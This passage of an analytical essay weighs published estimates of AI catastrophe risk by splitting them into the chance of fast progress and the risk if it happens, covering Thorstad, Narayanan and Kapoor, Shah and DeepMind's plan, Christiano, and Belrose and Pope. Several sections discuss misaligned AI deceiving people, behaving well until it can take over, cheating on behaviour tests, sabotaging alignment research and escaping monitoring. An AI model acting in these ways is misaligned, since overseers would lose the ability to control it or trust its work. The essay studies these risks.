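*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the idea of explosive self-improvement more directly. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will soon surpass ordinary human intelligence by orders of magnitude. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that its defenders have not supported the growth assumptions it needs.

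According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, those defenders expect the growth to come from many rounds of self-improvement. But even if each round is possible, that growth may not follow. Suppose the first round adds 10% of the system's original ability, and each later round adds four-fifths as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 8, 6.4 percentage points and so on, and their total never exceeds 50, however many rounds there are. If each round instead adds slightly more than the last, the total grows without limit. The hypothesis needs the gains to keep growing until ability has multiplied many times over.

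Thorstad looks for a defence of that assumption in the work of two other philosophers, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers supposes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it does, the conclusion follows quickly, but the supposition contains nearly everything a sceptic would dispute. Bostrom describes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

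rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An explosion requires optimisation power to grow faster than recalcitrance. Thorstad expects recalcitrance to grow too, because good ideas become harder to find and because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar argument from recent data and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

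If Thorstad is right, the most extreme part of the fast branch becomes much less likely, but much of the rest remains plausible, because a process with shrinking gains can still be very fast before it runs out. A company might automate its research, make five years' worth of improvements in six months and then slow sharply. That would be consistent with the paper, and it might still be more than auditors and legislators could handle.

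The paper assigns no probability to *f*, *R* or the total. It argues that an explosion is unlikely, but doesn't address what would happen if the growth assumptions turned out to be true, including whether people would survive.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, set out the most influential version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they reject fast takeoff scenarios.

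They distinguish inventing AI methods from making products, and both from people and organisations adopting those products. In his July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used the example of electric factories. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers, and this took about forty years. Narayanan expects similar reorganisation to be the slowest stage for AI and says it has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

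Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very intelligent system may have little power if nobody has connected it to anything important, or if intelligence alone isn't enough to get results. A drug developer needs clinical trials that can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, however good the molecule is. Nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too quickly. In the keynote, Narayanan argues that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, and that people are already close to the limit of what is possible on them. He thinks human performance on most other tasks depends more on learning and tools than on biology, so people with AI tools can stay ahead of AI systems acting alone.

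These claims lower *R* more than they lower *f*. A company could make five years of progress in five months while hospitals and factories stayed the same, and that would count as fast progress for *f*. Narayanan accepts that something like this could happen. He considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, achievable in the laboratory, and thinks an early form of it could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI.

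Narayanan does have a separate argument that bears on *f*. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at tasks such as creative research, which even people don't know how to score. A system that built its own successor might only have tried thousands of small variations and kept the ones that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". To replace human research fully, AI would have to match the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He presents his explanation of why AI lacks this creativity as a hypothesis that needs testing.

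How far slow adoption lowers *R* depends on how the catastrophe would happen. It lowers *R* most if people would first have to put AI in charge of companies, weapons or power grids. Narayanan thinks letting AI own and run companies would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity even if the AI were aligned, and he wants laws to prevent it. But in *AI 2027* people lose control inside the company that built the system, and AI companies adopt their own products first. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledged, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

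Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is 30%, with 20 percentage points from systems that people have put in charge of important things and 10 from misuse or from systems that act directly from a laboratory. If slow adoption prevented nine-tenths of the first kind, *R* would fall to 12%. Someone whose total estimate is 1% could then accept an *f* of up to about 8%, rather than about 3%. That estimate would still depend mostly on a low *f* or on other reasons for a low *R*.

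The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to this position in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress, and that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities" and that they describe the median outcome. A median forecast is compatible with a probability of up to about 50% for faster outcomes.

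| Holder | Stated *f* | Stated *R* | Stated total | Pairs this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | None | None | Under 10%, for a sudden takeover that kills everyone | *f* of 20% with *R* under 50%, or *f* of 50% with *R* under 20% |
| Hanson | None | None | Far below 1%, for the "foom" scenario only | *f* of 2% with *R* far below 50%, or *f* of 10% with *R* far below 10% |
| Thorstad | None | None | None | Any |
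| Narayanan and Kapoor | None, but a slow median outcome | None | None | *f* up to about 50%, with any *R* |

### Who has to prove what

The journalist Derek Thompson calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI, then asks, "But what if it's wrong?" He accepts that AI's economic effects have been ordinary so far, but worries that it develops abilities that surprise even its developers, so experience with earlier technologies may be a poor guide to its dangers. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes a related argument, that AI's gradual effect so far doesn't put it in the same class as electricity.

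Statistics can make this objection more precise. If an event has never happened in *n* comparable cases, the record alone rules out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/*n*. To get *f* below 1% from the record, a forecaster needs about 300 comparable technologies without an exception, and to get it below 0.1% she needs about 3,000. History contains thousands of inventions, but hardly any that could take over the work of inventing. The record is long and reassuring if she counts all inventions, but if she counts only changes in who or what does the thinking, she has perhaps one case, the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species.

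The sceptics answer that whoever predicts an unprecedented event bears the burden of proof. Thorstad asks defenders of an intelligence explosion for evidence of the growth they assume. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* goes further and criticises the habit of giving any frightening possibility a few per cent by default. It objects that some people distrust every particular story about AI catastrophe but still hold a vague worry that they put at a few per cent. In large systems, probabilities often approach zero or one. The chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is about one in a million, so rounding it up to 1% out of caution would overstate it by a factor of about ten thousand.

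The coin example is a good argument against a default of 1%, but only because the coins are independent. If there is a 1% chance that someone has supplied twenty double-headed coins, the chance of twenty heads is about 1%. Fast progress might have a similar common cause. AI that could do research well would speed up algorithm design, coding and experiments all at once, so a forecaster can't treat them as independent.

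The burden of proof also doesn't supply a probability. If defenders of the explosion fail to prove it, nobody should be confident in it, but it can still have a 20% chance of happening. With an *f* of 20%, the total can be 1% or less only if *R* is 5% or less. Someone who puts *f* below 3% needs positive evidence that fast progress won't happen, such as a bottleneck that automated researchers could not get around.

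In public policy, the burden of proof may reasonably fall on those who propose restrictions, because precautions have downsides of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on what companies may release need a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated, and when other measures could reduce it. They also doubt that such restrictions would last, since rivals can match the leading models within months and don't need a scarce material like enriched uranium to do so. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. These defences would help if progress turned out to be faster than they expect, provided that governments had built them beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in them.

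### Changes of view in 2026

The dispute shifted in November 2026, when METR, an independent group that measures AI abilities, published a report that Anthropic had commissioned about its own research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is unconvinced, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful and was about to sell shares to the public. Two years' progress in one year is also well short of the fast branch, though a step towards it.

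Many forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes people doing so after the report and thinks they should have done it months earlier. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he writes that giving superintelligence no significant chance that year is a clear mistake. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In 2018 he argued against sudden breakthroughs, and his warning doesn't require one, because progress compressed into a shorter time is enough.

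Other writers kept *f* low. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, accepts that AI is helping to build better AI but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Narayanan's position changed more narrowly. He had earlier told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would follow the same slow pattern as past technologies. In the July keynote he said that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work, and told Persuasion the same month that both good and bad effects would take decades.

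In September, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now does, and he saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Even if AI did every task that people can specify, he expected people to remain necessary for the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He called this human bottleneck "a good thing" because it gives people regular chances to check what the systems are doing. Full recursive self-improvement would remove the bottleneck, and he saw that as the point where human control could break. He therefore wants regulators to concentrate on self-improvement of this kind, and he welcomed a statement from OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

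On this view, the probability of fast progress depends partly on political choices. An enforced ban on the closed loop would lower *f* even if the technology were ready. The ban would have to require more than a person's signature at the end of each cycle, because a company could keep someone nominally in charge of research that nobody there understood.

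## The answer that progress may be fast but stays predictable

Someone can expect AI to improve very fast and still hold a low estimate of AI risk if she thinks people can cope with speed as long as no single step surprises them. She would then consider compressed progress fairly likely and fairly safe, and a jump very dangerous but unlikely. Rohin Shah gives the clearest numbers for this position. He leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team and is the first author of the company's safety plan, which assumes that there will be no large jumps.

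### Shah's numbers from 2019

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those who worry about humanity's long-term future did nothing more about it. This implies a risk of about 10%. He first said "80 to 90%" and settled on 90, but complained that it felt far too confident because nobody can predict the future. The interviewers describe the figure as "extremely rough" in their summary.

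Shah's 10% figure covers only extinction caused by AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. It leaves out a scenario in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems until they no longer have much say in it, which he thought could be an existential catastrophe even without deception. He also didn't give a deadline. However, he was imagining that the field of AI safety had vanished, leaving only its past work and some conscientious AI researchers, so his estimate for a world where the field continues should be lower. His figure is therefore a low estimate of one kind of catastrophe, and is weaker evidence about AI risk as a whole.

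His biggest reason for optimism was gradual takeoff, because he expected researchers to fix the cause of each small early failure instead of covering it up. He gave the example of AI systems that treated some groups unfairly. Once people noticed, they did a great deal of research on the problem while the systems stayed in use. He also thought extinction would almost certainly involve deception, because people would switch off an openly hostile system. He would be very surprised if no weaker system had tried to deceive people before one succeeded, though he admitted he had no particular argument to rule this out.

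Shah then said he would change his mind if the most powerful AI was below human level and, within a week, someone built one far smarter than any person. He put the chance of "doom" in that case at 70%, "maybe more", but said he trusted this number even less than his others because he didn't know what such a world would look like. For example, researchers might have seen the jump coming and prepared for it.

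These two numbers limit how likely he can think the jump is. If it has a 70% risk and everything else is perfectly safe, a total of 10% allows the jump a probability of at most 10/70, or about 14%. If the risk in all other futures is 5%, the probability *f* of this jump has to satisfy

0.7 × *f* + 0.05 × (1 − *f*) = 0.1,

which gives about 8%. The next table repeats the calculation with the other end of his "80 to 90%", and with a deadlier jump to allow for his "maybe more".

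| Total risk | Risk if the jump happens | Highest *f*, if all other futures are safe | *f*, if the risk in other futures is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 6% |
| 20% | 70% | 29% | 23% |
| 20% | 90% | 22% | 18% |

With inputs this rough, the answer can be anywhere from 6% to 29%. Shah also didn't define "doom". If he meant it to include a loss of control that leaves people alive, the chance of extinction after a jump would be below 70%, and *f* could be higher. But even in the loosest row, nobody who shares his numbers can think the one-week jump is as likely as not, because that would add 35 percentage points to the total.

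The ceiling applies only to that jump, which is a small part of the fast branch. Shah stressed this at the time. He disliked the phrase "slow takeoff" because the takeoff he expected was "not necessarily slow in calendar time". He meant that AIs twice, three times and four times as capable as a person would arrive in that order. He would also have worried if, a few months after the first of these, somebody had deployed a system ten thousand times as capable as a person.

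His bad case is best read as a jump rather than as compressed progress. An enormous number of AI researchers could in principle pack decades of work into a week, but he specified that no AI had reached human level before that week, so it's hard to see where decades of expert research would come from.

### Smooth in effort and sudden in time

In the 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will have no large jumps relative to inputs, which they call "approximate continuity". They also assume that automated research may set off a runaway feedback loop.

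A simple growth model that they use shows how the two assumptions can both hold despite sounding contradictory. Suppose that the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and *r*, the returns to research effort, is 2, a value chosen here only to make the effect easy to see. Each doubling of efficiency, from the first to the ninth, then requires cumulative effort to grow by about 41%. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort accumulates faster and faster. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

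| Doubling of efficiency | Growth in cumulative effort required | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 12 months |
| Third | 41% | 6 months |
| Fifth | 41% | 3 months |
| Seventh | 41% | 6 weeks |
| Ninth | 41% | About 3 weeks |

A plot of efficiency against effort, with both on logarithmic scales, would be a straight line. A plot of efficiency against the date would turn almost vertical in the fourth year. Real progress would probably accelerate less, because research also needs experiments, which use up chips. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model also ignores the new chips that factories would go on making, which would speed progress up.

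They expect smooth progress partly because so many people and so much money are at work on AI. Research on this scale splits into many small problems. If a better AI needs solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one just makes another the bottleneck. If one solution can replace another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. They also point out that scores on broad tests have so far mostly risen smoothly as developers scaled up their models.

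People who give this answer don't need progress to be perfectly smooth. They can accept a sudden gain if it doesn't take a model from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step. Moderately large gains worry them less because the disasters they have in mind depend on complex plans, and a system that fails half the time will struggle to complete one. They can also accept surprises that are rare enough for emergency work to deal with each one at reasonable expense. A surprise in one narrow skill is acceptable too, because the model would probably still lack other skills it needed to do serious harm. A large gain in every skill at once would fail the conditions on both size and narrowness.

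### Why this helps with speed but not with jumps

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Shah argued that smooth progress means a company doesn't need to test every new model for dangerous abilities just before release. It can rely on tests of the previous model, or on tests from a month earlier, if it sets the alarm threshold well below the level of real danger. Shah calls this gap a safety buffer. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, said they recorded the conversation on 4 December 2025.

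Suppose the buffer equals six months of progress at today's pace, and the company tests once a month. Even if a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, the alarm goes off with about five months to spare. If progress were ten times as fast, six months' worth would take 18 days, so AI could cross the whole buffer between monthly tests. But the company would know that it was using ten times as much research labour, and it could test every three days to keep the same margin, measured in progress.

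Now suppose a training run of ordinary size produces two years' worth of progress at once. If the previous model was just below the alarm threshold, the new one is 18 months of progress past the point of danger. Testing more often would have made no difference, because there was never a model inside the buffer to test. The company's records would have contained no warning either, because it had used no more chips or labour than usual.

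The same is true of forecasts. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* quotes Shah as saying that his team usually looks ahead "somewhere between three months and five years". At ten times today's pace, five years of progress would take six months. A team that had prepared for those five years would have to plan again within months, but it would still be preparing for roughly the right systems, whereas after a sudden jump it might be preparing for the wrong ones.

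In practice, people may not be able to invent new protections quickly enough. Daniel Filan raised this in episode 45 of his podcast AXRP with Samuel Albanie, who worked on the assumptions in the DeepMind plan. Albanie described a process in which developers estimate how far their current protections will hold and prepare the next set before they reach that point. Filan imagined those deadlines arriving every three days and then every day and a half, which would be too fast even for DeepMind's staff. Albanie agreed that at such a pace AI systems would have to do much of the safety research. He said progress would have to stop if those systems could not produce protections that people had enough confidence in.

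### Can safety research and government keep up?

Shah expects automated safety research to keep pace with the rest of AI research because he thinks the two are nearly the same work. In his kind of alignment research, people study what goes wrong with current models, forecast what will go wrong with the next few, and run ordinary machine-learning experiments to fix it. An AI system that can help make models more capable faster should be able to speed up this work too, provided the company gives it enough computing power. Researchers have only begun to test whether it can.

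In the DeepMind plan, Shah and colleagues expect to need what they call bootstrapping, in which one generation of AI helps align the next. They have two lines of defence against a misaligned system. They try to train the system to be aligned and, in case that fails, they monitor it and restrict its access so that it can't do severe harm. Bootstrapping depends on the training succeeding. Monitoring may prevent a misaligned system from escaping, but it can't make that system do its best work on aligning its successor, and people would find it hard to spot sabotage in research that nobody had done before. In *AI 2027*, people lose control at the bootstrapping step, even though progress is smooth enough to give them a warning.

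Shah also conceded a point to Wiblin that weakens the case for the buffer. He thought a new model was unlikely to be much more capable than expected, but that how "evil" it was could change a lot from one model to the next, because small changes in the last stage of training can have big effects on behaviour. He said that developers who rely on a model's good behaviour therefore do need to test each new version before they release it.

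So a smooth rise in ability doesn't guarantee a smooth change in behaviour. If a company produced a new model every few days, it would have to repeat the behaviour tests each time, and a good result for one model would be weak evidence about the next one. A capable system also has more reason to cheat on behaviour tests than on other kinds. Shah accepts that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, and that safety methods must still work when it crosses that point. He replies that many of the underlying difficulties, such as supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors, appear earlier and give people something to practise on. This is a reasonable hope for compressed progress, in which there are many intermediate systems, even if people have little time with each.

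The plan also requires somebody to stop when protections fall behind. Shah told Wiblin that his team advises the company and that Google's chief executive could overrule its recommendation. He doesn't want companies to make firm safety commitments, partly because researchers keep changing their minds about what is safest, and partly because he thinks companies can drop them later. He would rather have outside experts with deep access to the companies, and he agreed with Wiblin's comparison to the central-bank staff who constantly monitor large banks.

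Permanent supervisors of this kind would solve part of the problem of slow audits, because they wouldn't have to start from nothing with each new model. They would still need to be able to halt the work, or to persuade someone who could. Competition makes that harder, even if progress is smooth. Shah and colleagues concede that restraint by one developer may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead, and they leave this problem outside the scope of their technical plan.

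Shah is less hopeful about government. Governance takes different skills from machine-learning research, so AI systems that were excellent at research might be poor at governance. Even if they were good at both, he doubts officials would be as eager to use them as AI researchers will be. He had no specific failures in mind, but he said it would be "so shocking" if a century's worth of progress in a decade raised no problems that needed a government to solve. If he had to change careers, finding ways to speed up governance would be one of his top two choices.

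This worry falls largely outside Shah's 10% estimate from 2019, which covered AI systems that turn against people. A government that couldn't keep up might also fail to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons, or a small group from using obedient AI to take power. A reader who uses Shah's estimate in a total that includes such outcomes has to add some probability for them, and probably more for futures with very fast progress.

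### A likely explosion that takes years

According to Wiblin's summary, Shah thinks an intelligence explosion will probably happen eventually, but expects it to take years, not months, to get from the first automated researchers to the full explosion. He distinguishes between AI as a tool and AI as a population. A tool such as a microscope makes biologists more productive but doesn't produce more biologists. A population of AI researchers would come up with its own ideas, and people could copy it freely, so more ideas would lead to more researchers, who would produce still more ideas.

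Shah puts most of today's AI in the first group. Even a superhuman AI programmer would have ideas only about programming, which is one part of AI research. He compares it to the software that let engineers design chips on a computer instead of drawing the circuits by hand, which was a dramatic improvement but did not set off runaway progress in chip design. He also expects the first AI systems that can replace a researcher entirely to be expensive and inefficient, so companies would need time to bring the cost down before they could run many of them.

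If Shah is right, people will get years of warning, but they may still have to live through years' worth of progress within months at the end. In the table above, the process takes a little over three years up to the ninth doubling, but the last four doublings take less than six months. On his view, *f* is fairly high over a long enough period, and *R* has to be low for most of that branch.

How low the risk from compressed progress must be depends on the other terms in the estimate. Suppose, for example, that compressed progress happens in 60% of futures and a jump in 2%, that a jump carries Shah's 70% risk, and that the remaining 38% of futures carry a 3% risk. The jump then contributes 1.4 percentage points and the remaining futures about 1.1. To keep the total at 10%, compressed progress can contribute no more than about 7.5 points, so its own risk can be at most about 12%. Someone with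 these numbers has to believe that humanity would come through compressed progress at least seven times out of eight. That belief is demanding, but not absurd if safety research speeds up along with everything else.

The same numbers can't produce a total of 1%, because the risk from a jump alone is higher than that. To reach 1%, she would have to lower the chance of a jump to well below 1.4% and give compressed progress a risk of about 1% or less. So the belief that progress will stay predictable can support an estimate near 10% much more easily than one near 1%.

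### If continuity fails

Shah and colleagues think that if the assumption were false, and AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. The less predictable the next abilities are, the wider the safety margins have to be, and at some point wide enough margins would be impractical for any company.

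They separate this from two ways the current approach to AI could end. If it stops producing better systems, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the danger will also shrink. If a new approach replaces it, they will need to fundamentally rethink many of their plans.

The DeepMind plan defines the current approach very broadly, however. In the interview with Filan, Albanie said that it covers nearly any system that uses large amounts of computing power for learning and search, though not uploaded human brains. The brain-like learning method that Steven Byrnes expects would arguably be covered, because it would depend on learning even more than current models do. In that case, the plan would have to rely on its continuity assumption to exclude Byrnes's scenario, and that assumption is that AI will not rise suddenly to superintelligence.

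The plan also postpones a risk that is central to Byrnes's scenario. A system that keeps learning while people use it could develop new abilities and aims after its training, and this might undo whatever safety the training had given it. Shah and colleagues leave this "goal drift" for later because current models learn too weakly during use for it to happen, and they recommend watching for signs that this is changing. Watching is sensible if this kind of learning improves gradually, but if it arrives fully developed in a new kind of system, the company will discover the risk only when it already needs a remedy.

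None of this makes the plan a bad one. A company that tried to prepare for every conceivable jump would have little to work with, because it couldn't study the systems those jumps would produce. But the plan offers hardly any protection against a jump, so anyone who relies on it for a low estimate of risk needs good reason to think jumps are rare.

### Christiano expects continuity and much more risk

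Paul Christiano argued for continuous progress years before DeepMind published its plan. In a comment on his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he gave the alternative, a fast takeoff, a probability of about 30%. He defined a takeoff as fast if world output doubles within one year before it has ever completed a doubling within four years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in modern history, so in a slow takeoff people would see several years of extraordinary growth before the first year in which output doubles.

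He gave a 10–20% probability to the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines. He did not consider this a confident dismissal. He thought the future could be strange in many ways, such as rapid economic growth with only moderate automation of mental work, and he gave several of these about the same probability.

Because Christiano measures economic output and *f* concerns AI ability, his 30% is not an estimate of *f*. His slow takeoff can include compressed progress, so his *f* might well be above 30%. An economy could also meet his definition of fast without any jump in AI ability. If regulation and old habits kept AI out of most industries for years and then gave way, output might surge long after the technology had become capable. He chose the four-year threshold to be more abrupt than any historical precedent, but another participant in the discussion pointed to a data set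 with two such episodes around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, though he doubted the ancient figures.

He expects continuity for a reason similar to the one in the DeepMind plan. When something is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and progress in crowded fields is mostly gradual. A critic replied that this depends on how one defines a field. Before the Wright brothers, few people worked on aeroplanes, but many worked on flight if balloons and airships count. After a surprise breakthrough in AI, someone could always say that few people had worked on that particular technique, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

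Christiano answered that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody notices the new technique until it overtakes the old one. In a large field, people see its promise and invest heavily well before then, so outsiders can watch it catch up. This is a good answer for techniques that earn money or attention while they are still inferior. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, who thinks the decisive method will look useless until very late.

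In the same discussion, Christiano said he was predicting steady growth in what AI systems can do, not that AI would be safe or that the danger would appear gradually. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from systems that people build and 7 from still smarter systems that AI builds later. He gave a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future, through a takeover or some other cause, within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He warned that his answers changed from day to day and asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

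Christiano's estimate is not low. Even the narrower figure, 22%, is more than twice the 10% limit, so it barely limits the branch risk, *R*. If *f* is 30%, *R* could be as high as 73%. If *f* covers only the more extreme takeoffs, at 10–20%, the estimate puts no ceiling on *R*, because even certain catastrophe in those futures would contribute at most 20 percentage points to the total. These calculations combine guesses from different years about different things, but no plausible adjustment would make the limit tight. Christiano can therefore consistently believe that a fast takeoff would probably end in disaster.

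Jumps also can't explain most of Christiano's disagreement with Shah. Suppose Christiano gives extreme takeoffs a probability of 15% and a risk of 70%, the figure Shah used for his jump. They then account for 10.5 of the 22 percentage points in Christiano's estimate. The other 11.5 must come from the remaining 85% of futures, which gives those futures a risk of about 13.5%. If he became certain that no extreme takeoff would happen, his estimate would fall to that level, still above 10%. Shah's figures are compatible with a risk of 5% in futures without a jump. Both men expect progress to be continuous, so their disagreement about those futures must come from how hard they think it is to keep AI under control even when people can predict its progress.

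## The answer that alignment is easy enough for speed to matter little

Someone who thinks AI is much easier to control than Shah or Christiano think it is can put *R*, the risk in the fast branch, at a few per cent or less. The probability of that branch then hardly affects her total risk estimate. She has to believe that ordinary training gives AI systems roughly the aims their developers intend, and that it would still do so if years of progress happened in months.

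### Training as direct control

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case for easy alignment in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. In his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering".

Belrose had published the main argument earlier that year in the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. She compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see which neurons fire in a child's brain or adjust the connections between them, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. Even these crude methods work fairly well, since most people grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read and change any number inside a neural network, which is why Belrose calls it a "white box" and the brain a "black box".

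Developers change those numbers mainly by gradient descent. An algorithm works out whether slightly strengthening or weakening each connection in the network would improve the network's score on whatever the developers have chosen to measure. It then shifts all the connections a little in the better direction and repeats the process many times. Belrose thinks an AI could hardly trick this procedure, because the calculation covers everything that happens inside the network, including a secret plan to kill people. Training would probably remove such a plan, because it would not improve the score and gradient descent tends to favour the simplest network that scores well.

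This is a good argument against hidden plans that serve no purpose in training. It is less convincing about a system that behaves well only because it expects to be punished for behaving badly, since that system would score as well in training as a sincere one. For that case, Belrose's argument depends on sincerity being simpler, which is plausible but unproven.

She also argues that the brain's innate reward system is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet reliably gives people empathy for their friends and an instinct to care for their children. Developers can use far more detailed reward signals, so she concludes that they should be able to instil values at least as reliably. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to produce those human drives, and that the signals developers use approximate what adults say they prefer rather than whatever makes a child grow up compassionate.

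Inspecting a system takes far longer than adjusting it, because gradient descent runs at the speed of the chips while people need years to understand what they are looking at. Byrnes thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also says that having a network's numbers is a long way from understanding them, and adds that the understanding may come too late. Access to a system's inner workings is therefore a better reason for optimism if progress is gradual than if it is fast, unless AI takes over the inspection.

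### Why evolution may be a poor guide

Pessimists often compare AI training with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. They also point out that human abilities grew slowly for a long time and then rose quickly. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that both outcomes had causes that AI training lacks.

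In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope conservatively assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge built up roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. AI developers can't get a similar speedup, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones and discarding the results.

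Pope argues that contraception is also a misleading example. Each person learns afresh in the world they are born into, so modern people and their distant ancestors are two separate training runs. Contraception would be a worrying precedent if evolution had trained people in one environment and then released the same people into another.

Pope compares evolution to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from its explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if such a company had dominated the market, that would be worth knowing before trusting other carmakers. Critics interested in biology add that animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, from teaching their young to building dams, so Pope may exaggerate how much evolution had left unused. As language models that reason at length before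 answering have spread, some readers have also asked whether the analogy between evolution and AI training was partly right, since these models do a lot of work of their own between training updates.

Even if Pope is right on every point, he has only removed an argument that AI is dangerous. Showing that AI is safe still requires evidence from how AI systems behave.

### What the two optimists think about speed

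Belrose thinks speed matters. She writes that "almost all the catastrophic misalignment risk comes from these fast takeoff scenarios", in which one or a few AIs improve rapidly and discontinuously. Even somewhat discontinuous futures seem significantly riskier to her than continuous ones. She considers fast takeoff unlikely, partly because each further gain in a network's performance takes a much larger increase in computing power, and partly because abilities that seemed to appear suddenly turned out to develop gradually under better measures.

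If the joint 1% estimate reflects this view, nearly all of the estimated risk comes from jumps. A 2% chance of a jump would then imply a risk of about 50% if one happened, and a 10% chance would imply about 10%. Belrose's position is therefore close to Shah's. She thinks the risk from continuous progress is low because alignment is easy, and the risk from jumps is low because *f* is low.

Pope's view comes closer to keeping *R* low across the whole branch. He thinks fast takeoff could still happen, either because AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do, or because they seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thinks researchers can study early versions of both on current systems. He also expects each gain in ability to be limited to the areas the new training data covers.

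Most importantly, he expects alignment techniques to keep working as abilities grow. He lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances in AI, such as a better balance between model size and amount of data, and lower-precision arithmetic. He expects some interference but no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. Most of the eleven advances made the same kind of system cheaper or easier to train, so they are reasonable evidence about compressed progress made up of many such steps, but much weaker evidence about a jump to a different kind of system.

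Byrnes emphasises this last point because he expects superintelligence to be more like a brain than a language model. People can have a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose has answered that her argument doesn't depend on language models. She thinks it applies to almost any AI that developers align by adjusting its insides directly. She also thinks developers can run controlled experiments on an AI that they couldn't run on a person.

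Byrnes also argues that, even if she were right, an easy alignment method would protect people only if everyone used it. Some developers may deliberately build an AI that badly wants a particular result because they hope to make money, win a war or just see what happens. He thinks a catastrophic takeover would be likely even if the technical problem had an easy solution, although he admits that this depends on many uncertainties, including whether defence is easier than attack. Very fast progress would give governments less time to make careless developers adopt the method.

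### Five stages and 2.6%

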